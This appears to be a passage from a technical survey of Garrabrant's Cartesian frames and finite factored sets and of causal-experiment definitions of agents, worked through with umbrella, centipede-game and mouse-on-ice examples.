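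Suppose S is also controllable. Then one row lies entirely inside S and another entirely outside. Any column crosses both rows, so it contains worlds both inside and outside S, which we just showed is impossible. Since E is not empty, there is at least one column, so S cannot be both observable and controllable.

The same argument shows that anything both observable and ensurable is inevitable. If S is observable and some row lies inside S, then every column has at least one world in S and so lies entirely inside S.

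To observe the weather, the walker needs the conditional options. It isn't enough that the environment fully determines the weather, because this is also true for a walker who cannot see it. Both walkers have the same columns, "rain" and "sun", and neither affects which column obtains.

Garrabrant sees a hint of time in the theorem, although none of his definitions mentions time. On his reading, whatever an agent can observe must in some sense come before whatever it controls. For the walker who looks out of the window, the weather, which she observes, comes before the umbrella, which she controls. The frame of the walker who cannot see the weather gives no such order, because she neither observes nor controls the weather.

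### Duplicate rows and levels of detail

In 2021, Garrabrant presented part of the theory to philosophers in a paper with Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild. They treat rows with the same entries as the same act, because those rows lead to the same world in every environment. Likewise, they treat identical columns as the same environment. Two frames are *biextensionally equivalent* if deleting duplicate rows and columns from each leaves the same table, apart from the names of the options and environments. If the cells contain plays of a game, deleting the duplicates gives the reduced normal form that Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger use.

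Whether two options are duplicates depends on how much detail the worlds contain. Suppose the worlds record only whether the walker gets wet. For a walker who can see the weather, "always carry" and "carry only in rain" both keep her dry in every environment, and the other two options both leave her wet in rain. Deleting the duplicates leaves the same two rows as for a walker who cannot see the weather, so seeing the weather makes no difference at this level of detail.

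Adding detail can also make an observable fact unobservable. If the worlds record only the weather and the umbrella, setting an umbrella stand in advance gives the same table as looking out of the window, so the rain is observable in both cases. If the worlds also record how the walker set the stand, each of the four settings leads to different worlds. No row can then match one setting in rain and another in sun, so the rain is no longer observable. Whether she observes the rain therefore depends on which set of worlds the modeller chooses.

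Garrabrant and his co-authors connect this with a problem Savage raised about his own theory. People make decisions using a simplified "small world", and it is unclear why the best act there should still be best in a more detailed one. The theory of frames relates the two exactly by replacing each detailed world in the table with the simpler one it belongs to, but it does not show that the best act stays the same.

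### Comparing agents

The theory can also compare agents who have different options and face different environments. A *morphism* from one frame to another consists of two functions. The function g maps each option a of the first agent to an option g(a) of the second, and h maps in the opposite direction, from each environment f of the second agent to an environment h(f) of the first. For every a and f, a · h(f) in the first frame must be the same world as g(a) · f in the second.

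If there is a morphism from the first frame to the second, the second agent can ensure everything the first can, and in that sense is at least as strong. Suppose the row for a lies inside S. Every world g(a) · f in the row for g(a) equals a · h(f), which is in the row for a, so the row for g(a) lies inside S too. For example, there is a morphism from the walker who cannot see the weather to the one who can. It maps "always carry" and "never carry" to the options with the same names.

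### Agents inside agents

Game theorists assign each decision to a single player, so their models can't represent one agent as part of another. Garrabrant defines *subagents* by imagining a smaller game whose outcomes are the options of a larger agent. The subagent's choice and the behavior of its surroundings together determine what the larger agent does.

An *additive* subagent faces the same environment as the larger agent but has fewer options, like someone who has made a commitment. The walker who cannot see the weather is an additive subagent of the one who can, because deleting two rows from the second frame gives the first. In this theory, being unable to see the weather is equivalent to having promised to ignore it.

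A *multiplicative* subagent is like a member of a team. Its options combine with those of the other members to determine what the team does. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the theory in his *Alignment Newsletter*, gives the example of Alice and Bob, each of whom can press a red button. If the worlds record only whether anyone pressed it, the team has two options, "pressed" and "not pressed", and there is only one possible environment. Alice also has two options, but Bob is part of her environment, so her frame is as follows:

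| | Bob presses | Bob doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
| Alice presses | Pressed | Pressed |
| Alice doesn't press | Pressed | Not pressed |

She can ensure that someone presses the button but can't prevent it, while the team can do either. Bob's frame has the same form as hers, but their two frames alone do not determine the team's, since a third person might also be able to press the button. If the worlds also record who pressed it, one can recover the team's frame from the two individual frames.

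Any subagent of a larger agent is a multiplicative subagent of an additive one, so a modeller can always get it by removing some of the larger agent's options and then taking one member of the agent that remains. Subagents of subagents are also subagents. In the 2021 paper's example, a personal assistant may be a subagent of the sales department, which is a subagent of the company, without being a subagent of the finance department. A trade union and its members can each have a frame over the same set of worlds, so a modeller no longer has to choose whether the decision to strike belongs to the union or its members.

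The paper also uses frames to discuss whether rational individuals can form an irrational group. Kenneth Arrow's theorem on voting concerns groups whose members all rank the same alternatives, but in a theory of frames, a group can have options that none of its members has. Adding payoffs makes it possible to ask whether the group chooses well among its own options, just as one would ask about a single person.

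### Frames and game forms

A Cartesian frame is a game form with two players, the agent and the environment. Its ensurable sets are those for which the agent is alpha-effective, meaning that the agent has a row whose outcomes all lie in the set. Swapping the rows and columns, which Garrabrant calls taking the *dual*, gives a frame whose ensurable sets are those the environment can force.

A frame still contains more information than its list of ensurable sets. In the warehouse example, robot A can force the same outcomes whether or not delegation to robot B works. If delegation works, the "delegate" row contains "open" in one column and "closed" in the other. If it doesn't work, the row duplicates the "close" row. The two frames are therefore not equivalent.

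Observability closely resembles the normal form information sets of Mailath and colleagues. Their definition requires that a player can combine any two rows into one that matches the first row inside a subset of the columns and the second row outside it. If a fact S is observable, each column lies entirely inside or outside S, so S also picks out a subset of the columns. The rest of Garrabrant's definition then requires the same ability to combine rows. An observable fact appears to correspond to a normal form information set that includes all of the agent's options.

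The converse can fail. If the worlds record only whether the walker gets wet, her choice matters only in rain, so the rain column passes the test on rows. But she can be dry in rain or sun, so no set of worlds contains everything in the rain column and nothing in the sun column. In a normal form information set, the player acts as if she knew something about the columns, while a fact is observable in Garrabrant's sense only if the worlds record it. A normal form information set can also include only some of a player's rows, which Garrabrant can represent only after changing the frame.

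Garrabrant describes much of his project as trying to infer extensive-form games from normal-form games, which Swinkels and colleagues were also working on. This is a parallel rather than a stated influence, since he names game theory in general as a source but not their work.

Logic has an even closer parallel. Lafont and Streicher (1991), in *Games semantics for linear logic*, define a "game" as a set of strategies, a set of "co-strategies" and a function that assigns a value to each pair of the two. Mathematicians call this structure a Chu space, and Garrabrant calls it a Cartesian frame. Lafont and Streicher used it to interpret linear logic, in which an assumption cannot be reused freely, and pointed out that it generalizes both finite-dimensional vector spaces and topological spaces. Garrabrant acknowledges that his operations on frames closely match those of linear logic. He gave the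 structure a new name because he interprets it as being about agents, which raises different mathematical questions, such as how to define control and observation.

### Time and the centipede game

A frame doesn't represent time, so a row can cover a whole year of choices. The agent's observable facts are then only those she can use from the start of the year. To represent what she learns later, Garrabrant *externalizes* her earlier choices, which means moving them into the environment. For example, suppose Alice decides whether to cook or eat out and then picks a recipe or a restaurant. If we externalize her first decision, the environment determines whether she cooks, and each of her options specifies both a recipe to use if she cooks and a restaurant to go to if she eats out.

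Rohin Shah explains the resulting idea of time with a game of chess. Alice plays white, so her first move can't depend on Bob's reply, and his reply is not observable in her original frame. If we externalize her first move, the agent that remains makes all her later moves, and it can observe Bob's reply. Repeating this for each move gives a series of frames, each a subagent of the one before, in which Alice controls less and observes more.

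The centipede game is a difficult case for this approach. Its reduced table is not the full table of any ordinary tree, and Garrabrant's theory treats duplicate rows as irrelevant, so it can't restore the rows that the reduction removed.

The order of moves can still be recovered. Recall that player 1 can stop at once, which is play 1. Otherwise, player 2 can stop, which is play 2, and if he continues, player 1 chooses between plays 3 and 4. The definitions give the following results for the reduced table:

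1. Player 1 controls {1}, {1, 3}, {1, 4} and the complements of these sets. She observes nothing except the empty set and the set of all plays.
2. Player 2 observes {1} and its complement {2, 3, 4}. Player 1's decision whether to stop at once therefore comes before his move.
3. Externalizing that decision leaves player 1 with only her last choice:

| | Player 1 stopped at once | Player 1 continued, player 2 stopped | Both continued |
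|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the end | Play 1 | Play 2 | Play 3 |
| Continue at the end | Play 1 | Play 2 | Play 4 |

In this frame, player 1 can observe {2}, the fact that player 2 stopped, so player 2's move comes before player 1's last choice. This order is correct, and we derived it without finding a tree. The counterexample rules out deriving time by first reconstructing a tree with exactly these strategies. Here we can still derive an order among facts from who observes what others control.

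Such an order will often be incomplete. In the sealed-envelope version of the ultimatum game, neither player observes what the other controls, so the frame does not determine who moved first. That seems right, since Thompson had shown that swapping such moves does not change the reduced table. Frames therefore give an order of information, which may omit part of the order in which events happened.

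### What frames leave out

Garrabrant left game theory's payoffs out of Cartesian frames. He says he is trying to describe only what an agent could do, not what it does or should do. Replacing each world in a frame with two payoffs, one for the agent and one for the environment, gives a normal-form game, although Garrabrant finds it a bit strange for an environment to have payoffs.

Frames have no probabilities either. The best choice for a walker who cannot see the weather depends on the chance of rain, so she can't work it out from a frame, even with the payoffs restored. The 2021 paper leaves probabilities over environments to future work.

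Pearl takes variables as given. Garrabrant's main departure is that he starts from a set of worlds and wants to derive the variables, or to allow several incompatible ways of dividing the worlds into variables. Frames achieve only part of this. Any set of worlds can serve as a yes-or-no variable, so the modeller doesn't have to list "weather" and "umbrella" in advance. But the modeller still has to supply one division for each frame, between the agent's options and the environment's.

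The agent's options are therefore primitive. The 2021 paper defends this choice by noting that decision theory already assumes a set of acts. Most formal work on rational choice is about which act is best, while the paper studies the acts themselves, including how they change with the level of description and how different agents' acts combine. It quotes the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's definition of an act as a proposition that the agent can make true if he pleases. In a frame, such a proposition is an ensurable set.

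### Objections

A theory that takes free choice as primitive can't explain what it is to have a choice. If the world follows deterministic laws, only one of the walker's rows ever happens, and the theory doesn't explain what makes the other rows possible. Rohin Shah concludes that one cannot apply frames directly to deterministic physical laws. He suggests that they describe what agency looks like "from the inside", to something that is already choosing. Garrabrant openly states that free choice is his most basic assumption. This is a fair reply if the aim is to compare agents' options, but it doesn't explain what having a choice is. Pearl similarly doesn't explain where interventions come from.

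The definition also applies to things that nobody would call agents. In another of Rohin Shah's examples, the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, and the ice sheets may or may not melt. The world is hot if both happen, neutral if one does and cool if neither does. By trapping sunlight, the atmosphere can ensure that the world is at least neutral, although it controls nothing. Shah chose the example because it is unnatural and says that the atmosphere should not be modelled as an agent, but the definition doesn't exclude it. Any environment also becomes an agent if one swaps the rows and columns. Frames can describe an agent that someone has already picked out but don't help to find one, so Shah tells his readers not to expect a method for finding agents inside a neural network. He still thinks the theory is the first nice formalization of where to draw the boundary around an agent,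 because it lets one compare different boundaries.

Observability is also all or nothing. Suppose the walker can see the weather but would never carry an umbrella only in sun, so the modeller leaves out that row. She can still carry one only in rain, which means using what she sees. But no row now matches "never carry" in rain and "always carry" in sun, so by the definition she cannot observe the weather. Garrabrant hoped that derived notions would be easier to approximate than primitive ones. This example shows why an approximate version of observability would be useful, but the definition does not provide one.

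Finally, each environment in a frame can specify how the world depends on the agent's choice, although having a world in every cell seems to assume that the environment is independent of that choice. The 2021 paper introduces frames with Newcomb's problem, using rows for taking one box or both and columns for a full or empty opaque box. If the predictor is accurate, two of the four cells are nearly impossible. The modeller could instead use a column for "the predictor is right", in which taking one box leads to $1,000,000 and taking both leads to $1,000. Choosing the columns is then the same as choosing which node the agent intervenes on, and the modeller has to do this before writing down the frame.

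## Finite factored sets and the derivation of variables and time, 2021–2024

A Cartesian frame takes the boundary between an agent and its environment as given, and Pearl's method for inferring causal order takes the variables as given. In 2021, Scott Garrabrant presented a theory that tries to derive both the variables and their order. In *Finite Factored Sets*, the slides for a talk on the theory, Garrabrant praises Pearl's method but also calls it "cheating", because the words "given a collection of variables" hide a lot of the work.

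*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) gives the example of a doctor who misidentifies a symptom and so reasons from the wrong variables. A method that only looks for arrows between those variables can't correct the mistake. Garrabrant instead starts from a finite set of possible worlds, with a probability for each, and treats every partition of the set as a variable. Even a set of four worlds has 15 partitions, many of which are functions of one another. Pearl's method handles such variables badly, so Garrabrant replaced the causal diagram with a different structure.

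### Factorizations

A *factorization* of a set is a collection of partitions, each with at least two parts, such that choosing one part from each partition always picks out exactly one element of the set. These partitions are called *factors*. For example, suit and rank factorize a pack of cards, because each combination of suit and rank matches exactly one card. A *finite factored set* is a finite set with one of its factorizations.

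One can split the four worlds of the umbrella case (ur, us, nr and ns, with u for umbrella and r for rain) into two pairs in three ways:

| Partition | Parts |
|---|---|
| Weather | {ur, nr} and {us, ns} |
| Carrying | {ur, us} and {nr, ns} |
| Agreement | {ur, ns} and {us, nr} |

"Agreement" records whether the walker's choice suits the weather. A set of four elements has exactly four factorizations:

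- weather and carrying;
- weather and agreement;
- carrying and agreement;
- a single factor that puts each world in a part of its own.

The three partitions in the table don't form a factorization together, because no world has rain, an umbrella and disagreement. The numbers of parts in the factors must multiply to the size of the set, so a factorization of a five-element set can have only one factor. A set of six elements has 61 factorizations, and a set of eight has 1,681. Garrabrant was surprised that the standard online catalogue of integer sequences didn't contain these numbers, and he added them.

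### Histories and time

The *history* of a partition is the smallest set of factors that determines which part any element is in. Garrabrant calls two partitions *orthogonal* if their histories share no factors. A partition X is *before* a partition Y if Y's history contains X's, and *strictly before* Y if Y's history also contains other factors.

The order of the same three variables therefore depends on the factorization:

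| Factors | History of weather | History of carrying | History of agreement | What comes last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, carrying | Weather | Carrying | Both | Agreement |
| Weather, agreement | Weather | Both | Agreement | Carrying |
| Carrying, agreement | Both | Carrying | Agreement | Weather |
| Single factor | The factor | The factor | The factor | No strict order |

This relation is called time because of the order in which the variables become known. The factors are independent sources of randomness, and someone who learns their values one by one, in any order, will always know the earlier variable by the time she knows the later one.

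The slides illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which each cell lives or dies at every step according to its own state and those of its eight neighbours. The factors are the starting states of the cells. The history of a cell after one step is a square of nine starting cells, and after two steps a square of 25. A cell after one step is strictly before a cell after three steps only if they are at most two rows and two columns apart, the farthest an effect can travel in two steps. In this case the derived order matches the order in which one state can influence another.

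Learning a fact can change a history. Suppose the factors are two coin tosses and someone learns that the coins match. The result of the first toss then determines the result of the second. Garrabrant therefore requires a history, when a fact is known, to contain every factor that the fact ties to the others in it, so the history of the first coin now contains both tosses. Two partitions X and Y are orthogonal given a third, Z, if their histories have no factor in common given each part of Z.

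### The fundamental theorem

None of these definitions uses probability. Garrabrant connects them to data through what he calls the fundamental theorem, which is that X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if they are independent given Z in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent of one another.

The proof turns probabilities into polynomials. Take weather and agreement as the factors, and write *r* and *s* for the probabilities of rain and sun, and *a* and *d* for those of agreement and disagreement. Each set of worlds has a polynomial with one term per world:

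| Set of worlds | Polynomial |
|---|---|
| Rain | ra + rd = r(a + d) |
| Agreement | ra + sa = a(r + s) |
| Umbrella | ra + sd |
| Rain and agreement, or rain and umbrella | ra |
| All worlds | (r + s)(a + d) |

Two events are independent if the product of their polynomials equals the polynomial for both events occurring together times the polynomial for all worlds. For rain and agreement, both sides are ra(r + s)(a + d), so they are independent whatever values the variables take. For rain and umbrella, cancelling the common factors leaves ra + sd on one side and ra + sa on the other. If sun is possible, these are equal only when *a* = *d*, which means the walker is wrong exactly half the time.

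The general proof that orthogonality implies independence works in the same way. If X and Y have separate histories, their polynomials break into separate pieces, and the two sides of the equation contain the same pieces. The converse is harder to prove, and it starts from the fact that if the equation holds for all positive values, the two sides must be the same polynomial. Garrabrant breaks the polynomial for each part of Z into pieces that cannot be broken up further, each involving its own group of factors. He shows that each piece also appears unchanged either in all the polynomials for X or in all those for Y. A group of factors whose piece never changes gives no information about that variable, so no factor can be in both histories.

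*Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) restates the theory in the ordinary language of random variables and strengthens the theorem. Among the distributions that make the factors independent, the independence now has to hold only in those close to a particular one. It then holds in the rest, because a polynomial that is zero throughout a small region is zero everywhere.

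### Which came first, the rain or the umbrella?

Suppose a researcher has records of a walker on many days. It rained with probability 0.3, and her choice agreed with the weather with probability 0.9 whether it rained or not:

| | Rain | Sun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| No umbrella | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Weather and umbrella carrying are dependent, since rain and an umbrella occur together with probability 0.27, whereas independence would give 0.3 × 0.34 = 0.102. Pearl's method can't determine the direction of causation from these two variables alone, because an arrow either way would fit the records.

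Garrabrant's theory also covers agreement. Rain and agreement occur together with probability 0.27, which equals 0.3 × 0.9, so they are independent. Carrying and agreement also occur together with probability 0.27, but they are dependent because 0.34 × 0.9 is 0.306. Of the three factorizations with two factors, only weather and agreement fits the data, and in it weather comes before carrying.

The single-factor factorization fits any data, and there might also be hidden factors that the four worlds don't record. Garrabrant therefore defines a *model* of the worlds as a factored set, possibly a larger one, with a function from its elements to the worlds. He then asks what is true in every model that has the observed orthogonalities. In the umbrella case, the argument is short:

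1. Carrying and agreement together determine the weather, so every factor in the history of the weather is in the history of carrying or of agreement.
2. Weather and agreement are orthogonal, so their histories have no factor in common. The history of carrying must therefore contain the whole history of the weather.
3. By the same argument, the history of carrying contains the whole history of agreement.
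4. Agreement varies, so its history has at least one factor. This factor is in the history of carrying but not in that of the weather, so the weather is strictly before carrying.

### The assumption about coincidences

The argument requires assuming that an independence in the data reflects an orthogonality in the underlying structure, not a coincidence of the particular probabilities. This is similar to Pearl's faithfulness assumption, and Garrabrant acknowledged in the AXRP interview that the two theories share this limitation. But Garrabrant applies the assumption to every partition of the worlds, not only to the variables in a diagram as Pearl does, so there are many more coincidences to rule out.

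For example, the same records could arise if carrying the umbrella affected the weather. The walker would carry it with probability 0.34, and it would rain with probability 0.79 if she did and 0.05 if she didn't. Weather and agreement would then be independent only because of these particular probabilities. If she started carrying it half the time, rain and agreement would occur together with probability 0.40, but independence would require 0.37.

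A coincidence in the probabilities can also lead to a contradiction in the theory. Suppose it rains with probability 0.5 and the walker is still right nine times in ten. She then carries an umbrella with probability 0.5, and agreement is independent of both carrying and the weather. By the argument above, the weather and carrying are each strictly before the other, so no factored set fits. Pearl's method, applied to weather and carrying, would fail to find a direction but would not produce a contradiction.

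Probabilities of exactly one half are common in practice, because someone who knows nothing about two possibilities may well treat them as equally likely. In the AXRP interview, Garrabrant suggested adding symmetries to a factored set, such as a rule that two factors are interchangeable, but he hadn't worked out how to infer time from sets with symmetries.

The method also requires the walker's behaviour to be very regular. In the earlier umbrella records, people's choices suited the weather 90 per cent of the time in rain and 80 per cent in sun. No two of weather, carrying and agreement are independent in those records, so the argument doesn't apply. Garrabrant suggests that one might sometimes infer time without any independence, because a few factors can produce only some of the possible distributions over many worlds, but he doesn't develop a method for doing so.

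### Could Pearl just add a variable?

A defender of Pearl can answer that the umbrella case doesn't need a new theory, because a researcher can add a column for agreement. Weather and agreement then behave like the two coins, and carrying behaves like the bell, so Pearl's method gives the diagram weather → carrying ← agreement, with the same order as the factored set.

This answer is correct for the umbrella case. Agreement even fits naturally into a structural causal model. If the walker follows a forecast that is right nine times in ten, whether the forecast is right is the background factor in the equation for the umbrella. Testing functions of the variables isn't entirely new either. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a 2017 method by Ciarán Lee and Robert Spekkens that infers causes from independences involving such functions, but only for two yes-or-no variables.

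Garrabrant's first reply is that somebody still has to think of adding agreement as a variable. In his theory, every partition counts as a variable, so the question of whether agreement is independent of the weather comes up automatically. He described the deeper disagreement to AXRP as "variable non-realism", the view that a variable is only the information it contains. On this view, if two variables are exact copies, it makes no sense to ask which of them a third one responds to, whereas an arrow in a causal diagram has to start at one or the other.

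A second reply is that no diagram can include every function of its variables and remain faithful. Garrabrant and colleagues show this with an average. Suppose a boiler's setting depends on the average temperature of several rooms, plus some noise. Knowing the individual temperatures doesn't help predict the setting once we know the average, and knowing the average doesn't help once we know all the temperatures. Any diagram with both separations would make the setting independent of the temperatures and the average altogether, which is false. The obvious diagram, temperatures → average → setting, misses the second independence, whereas a factored set can represent both.

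A defender of causal diagrams could reply that nobody needs the temperatures and their average in the same diagram. Some researchers draw a separate causal model for each level of detail and define how one model translates into another. Garrabrant and colleagues think researchers separate the levels because diagrams can't hold both at once. They want one theory that covers both levels, such as the energy of each particle in a gas and the temperature of the gas.

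Garrabrant's complaint seems right, but his theory only partly removes the need for given variables. The modeller no longer chooses among partitions, but still has to choose the set of worlds, and therefore which distinctions to include in the data. If the data don't include the wind, no partition of the four worlds will represent it. A hidden factor could stand for it, but the modeller couldn't tell from the theory that this factor was the wind.

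The theory adds a way to say that some variables are more basic than others. Garrabrant adapts an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which a symbol is either 0 or 1 and, independently, either blue or green. The symbol can also be described by its number and by whether it is "grue", meaning a green 0 or a blue 1. Number and colour are orthogonal, and grue comes after both, which gives a reason to treat colour as a more natural concept than grue. In the umbrella case, the same test makes agreement more basic than carrying an umbrella. This is reasonable if agreement represents the accuracy of a forecast, but it shows that the test identifies independent sources of variation, which may not be the things people have words for.

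The derived order also doesn't provide all of Pearl's interventions. Suppose the walker carried an umbrella in rain, and we ask what would have happened had she left it at home. With weather and agreement as the factors, we could keep the rain and change agreement, for a payoff of 0, or keep agreement and change the weather, for a payoff of 10. Pearl's do(Umbrella = left) keeps the rain. The factored set doesn't determine which factor to change, since weather and agreement both come before carrying. Garrabrant calls a partition *counterfactable* if its value fixes the values of all the factors in its history, and carrying an umbrella doesn't meet this condition.

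### From causal diagrams to factored spaces

One can turn any causal diagram with finitely many values into a factored set. Garrabrant and colleagues create a separate factor for each variable and each combination of values of its parents. For the diagram weather → carrying, this gives three factors:

- the weather;
- what the walker would do in rain;
- what she would do in sun.

The set has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 elements. Each specifies the weather and one of the walker's four strategies in the game-theoretic sense, such as "carry only in rain". The last two factors are independent of each other. Hammond and colleagues made the same assumption about how agents randomize when they defined counterfactuals in games.

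Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables in the diagram are d-separated exactly when they are orthogonal in this factored set. Their theorem about orthogonality and independence therefore includes the older theorem about d-separation and independence as a special case. They also prove that one variable is an ancestor of another in the diagram exactly when the first is strictly before the second in the factored set. In the example, the history of the weather has one factor and the history of carrying has all three, so the weather is strictly before carrying.

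The construction also shows how much the umbrella argument depends on ruling out coincidences. With these three factors, agreement depends on the weather and on both of the walker's responses, so it isn't orthogonal to the weather. Agreement and weather are independent in the records only because she makes mistakes equally often in rain and in sun. A person could easily have two separate habits with the same error rate. The weather would still come first, but the argument for that would rest on the false assumption that the independence isn't a coincidence.

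The 2021 and 2024 versions both cover only finite sets. Garrabrant conjectured that the theorem also holds for infinite sets with finitely many factors, but he gave an example in which it seems to fail with infinitely many. In an endless series of coin tosses, one event is that every toss lands heads, and another is that every toss lands tails. If the tosses are independent, at least one of these events has probability zero, so the two events are always independent. Yet each event depends on every toss, so the two shouldn't count as orthogonal.

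A variable's history is the smallest set of tosses that determines it, and with infinitely many tosses there may be no smallest set. For example, one can tell whether only finitely many tosses land heads without looking at the first ten tosses, or the first million. Any set of tosses that settles the question still settles it after one toss is removed, so no such set is the smallest. The restriction to finite sets matters to Garrabrant because he hopes to apply the theory to physics, where time is continuous. He also didn't know whether an algorithm could always decide if a given order follows from a list of orthogonalities.

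### Frames, beliefs and agents

Garrabrant told AXRP that the theory grew out of his dissatisfaction with Cartesian frames. A frame assumes that the agent's choice and the environment can each be changed without changing the other. He wanted to explain what makes two things separately adjustable, which led him to orthogonality. He also thinks that frames mostly failed to capture time and that factored sets succeed.

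According to Garrabrant, a model with two factors is in effect a Cartesian frame that doesn't label which factor is the agent. If the agent is a team, the model can have three factors, one each for a member, the rest of the team and the environment.

He also gives a new definition of observation. An agent's choice observes a fact if the choice is orthogonal to whether the fact is true and, if the fact is false, to everything the agent cares about. The agent can then safely assume that the fact is true when choosing. In the three-factor model of the umbrella case, the walker's response to rain meets both conditions for rain, since it doesn't affect the weather and makes no difference in sun. Her response to sun meets them for sun, so Garrabrant counts her whole strategy as observing the weather, as in a frame. But in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an agent doesn't observe the contents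 in this sense, because they depend on her choice.

The definition of a factored set doesn't mention agents, beliefs or payoffs. Garrabrant hopes the theory will help with the loop between a chess player's move and the opponent's reply. He treats the player's guess about the reply as a less detailed version of what later happens. A less detailed partition is never later than a more detailed one, so the guess can come before the move and the move before the full reply. The interviewer on AXRP objected that guesses can be wrong, so a guess isn't strictly a function of what happens. Garrabrant agreed but said the relation can still hold in a simplified model of the situation.

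Any partition can serve as the agent in these definitions, including one that nobody would call an agent. Garrabrant said in the interview that he didn't want to decide which partitions count, but also that the theory had left him more confused about how to define an agent. He had previously thought of agency as a kind of time travel, in which the future affects the past through an agent's model of it. With factored sets, he had what he called a vague hope of defining agents as places where two orders of time differ. In physical time, for example, a person drives to the shop before eating, but in her reasoning the meal comes first, because it is the reason for the drive.

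## Agents identified by causal experiments, 2022–2026

In Garrabrant's example, an experimenter can test whether the meal is the reason for the drive. If the shop had moved to another street and the person knew this, she would drive there instead.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents in terms of causal experiments. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its strategy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, published a journal version in 2023. They note that their definition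 closely matches Garrabrant's idea of agents as ways for the future to influence the past.

In a causal game, the modeller marks some variables as decisions and others as utilities, then works out how strategies would respond to a change. In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (2022), Kenton and colleagues start from the responses and work out which variables are decisions and utilities. They do this because researchers use influence diagrams to find out what an AI system has an incentive to do, and need to know whether those diagrams are accurate.

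### A mouse on ice

A mouse stands in the middle of three squares in a row and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's payoff is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The causal diagram has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position and another from its position to the payoff.

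If the mouse goes right, it can get the cheese by arriving there as intended or by slipping to the left when the cheese happens to be there. The probability is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it goes left, the probability is 0.30. Changing the ice or the usual place of the cheese can reverse this:

| Chance of moving as intended | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it goes right | Success if it goes left | Best choice |
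|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

A clockwork toy that always rolls to the right would behave just like the mouse in the first row. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to change the probabilities and see whether the strategy changes too. Changing the probabilities is an intervention on mechanism variables. The slipperiness of the ice is the mechanism for the mouse's position, the usual place of the cheese is the mechanism for the mouse's payoff, and the mouse's strategy is the mechanism for its choice.

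The mouse also has to find out about the change, so Kenton and colleagues imagine the experimenter putting the mouse on the ice many times. An intervention on a mechanism applies in every round, so the mouse can learn from earlier rounds. The experimenter measures the mouse's strategy once it stops changing. An intervention on an ordinary variable, such as carrying the mouse to the left square, happens in a single later round, when it is too late for the mouse to adapt.

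### The three algorithms

The first algorithm draws a diagram of all the variables, including the mechanisms. To test for an arrow from one variable to another, the experimenter holds everything else fixed, changes the first variable and checks whether the second responds. For the mouse, this gives an arrow from choice to position, another from position to payoff, and one from each mechanism to its own variable. It also gives arrows from the slipperiness of the ice and the usual place of the cheese to the mouse's strategy. These last two arrows distinguish the mouse from the toy, because replacing one mechanism in Pearl's models leaves the others unchanged.

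The mouse adapts to both the ice and the cheese, but it only cares about its position as a way to get the cheese. To separate goals from means, the algorithm also uses interventions that make a variable ignore its usual causes. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is *terminal* if it meets two conditions:

- The mechanism of V still responds when the variables that W directly affects ignore W. Whoever sets V therefore cares about W for its own sake.
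- The mechanism of V stops responding when the variables that V directly affects ignore V. V therefore adapts because of its effects.

If the experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether the mouse gets cheese, regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to adapt to the ice, so the arrow from the ice to its strategy isn't terminal. The payoff affects nothing else in the diagram, so the arrow from the usual place of the cheese meets the first condition. It also meets the second, because the mouse would stop adapting to the cheese if its choice had no effect on its position.

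The second algorithm uses these labels to identify agents. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. In the example, the algorithm finds one agent, which chooses a direction to get cheese.

The third algorithm turns a game diagram back into a mechanism diagram, using Koller and Milch's test for strategic reliance. For each decision, it draws an arrow to the decision's strategy from the mechanism of every variable the decision relies on. An arrow is terminal if it comes from the mechanism of one of the agent's utilities and the decision affects that utility along a path that doesn't pass through the agent's other utilities. Kenton and colleagues prove that converting a game diagram to a mechanism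 diagram and back returns the original game. Converting a mechanism diagram to a game diagram and back can lose information, because a mechanism diagram may contain arrows that a game diagram cannot show.

One such arrow matters for systems that recommend online content, which might learn to push people towards extreme views because their clicks are then easier to predict. In 2021, Tom Everitt and others proposed rewarding a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. They concluded from an influence diagram that the system would then have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. But engineers would probably build the model from past clicks, which depend on how people reacted to earlier recommendations. If people started reacting differently, the predictions would change, and so would the system's strategy. The mechanism diagram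 includes this dependence, which is missing from the influence diagram.

The same tests can show whether the walker with the umbrella can see the weather before she decides. If she can't, lowering the probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.2 takes it below her threshold of 0.25 and changes her strategy. Her diagram therefore has an arrow from the weather's mechanism to her strategy. A walker who looks out of the window carries an umbrella only in rain, whatever the probability, so her diagram lacks this arrow. Both walkers would change their strategy if someone paid them enough to get wet. A person who carries an umbrella from unbreakable habit would not respond to either change and so isn't an agent in this sense.

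### What the proof assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the first two algorithms recover the correct diagram of a game under five assumptions:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form a single group, connected by the effects of the decisions on the utilities and separate from every other agent's group.
2. Whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms, the agents play a subgame perfect equilibrium.
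3. An agent with several equally good strategies chooses between them by a fixed order of preference, so it never switches without a reason.
4. Terminal arrows point only to the mechanisms of decisions.
5. The experimenter can make a variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

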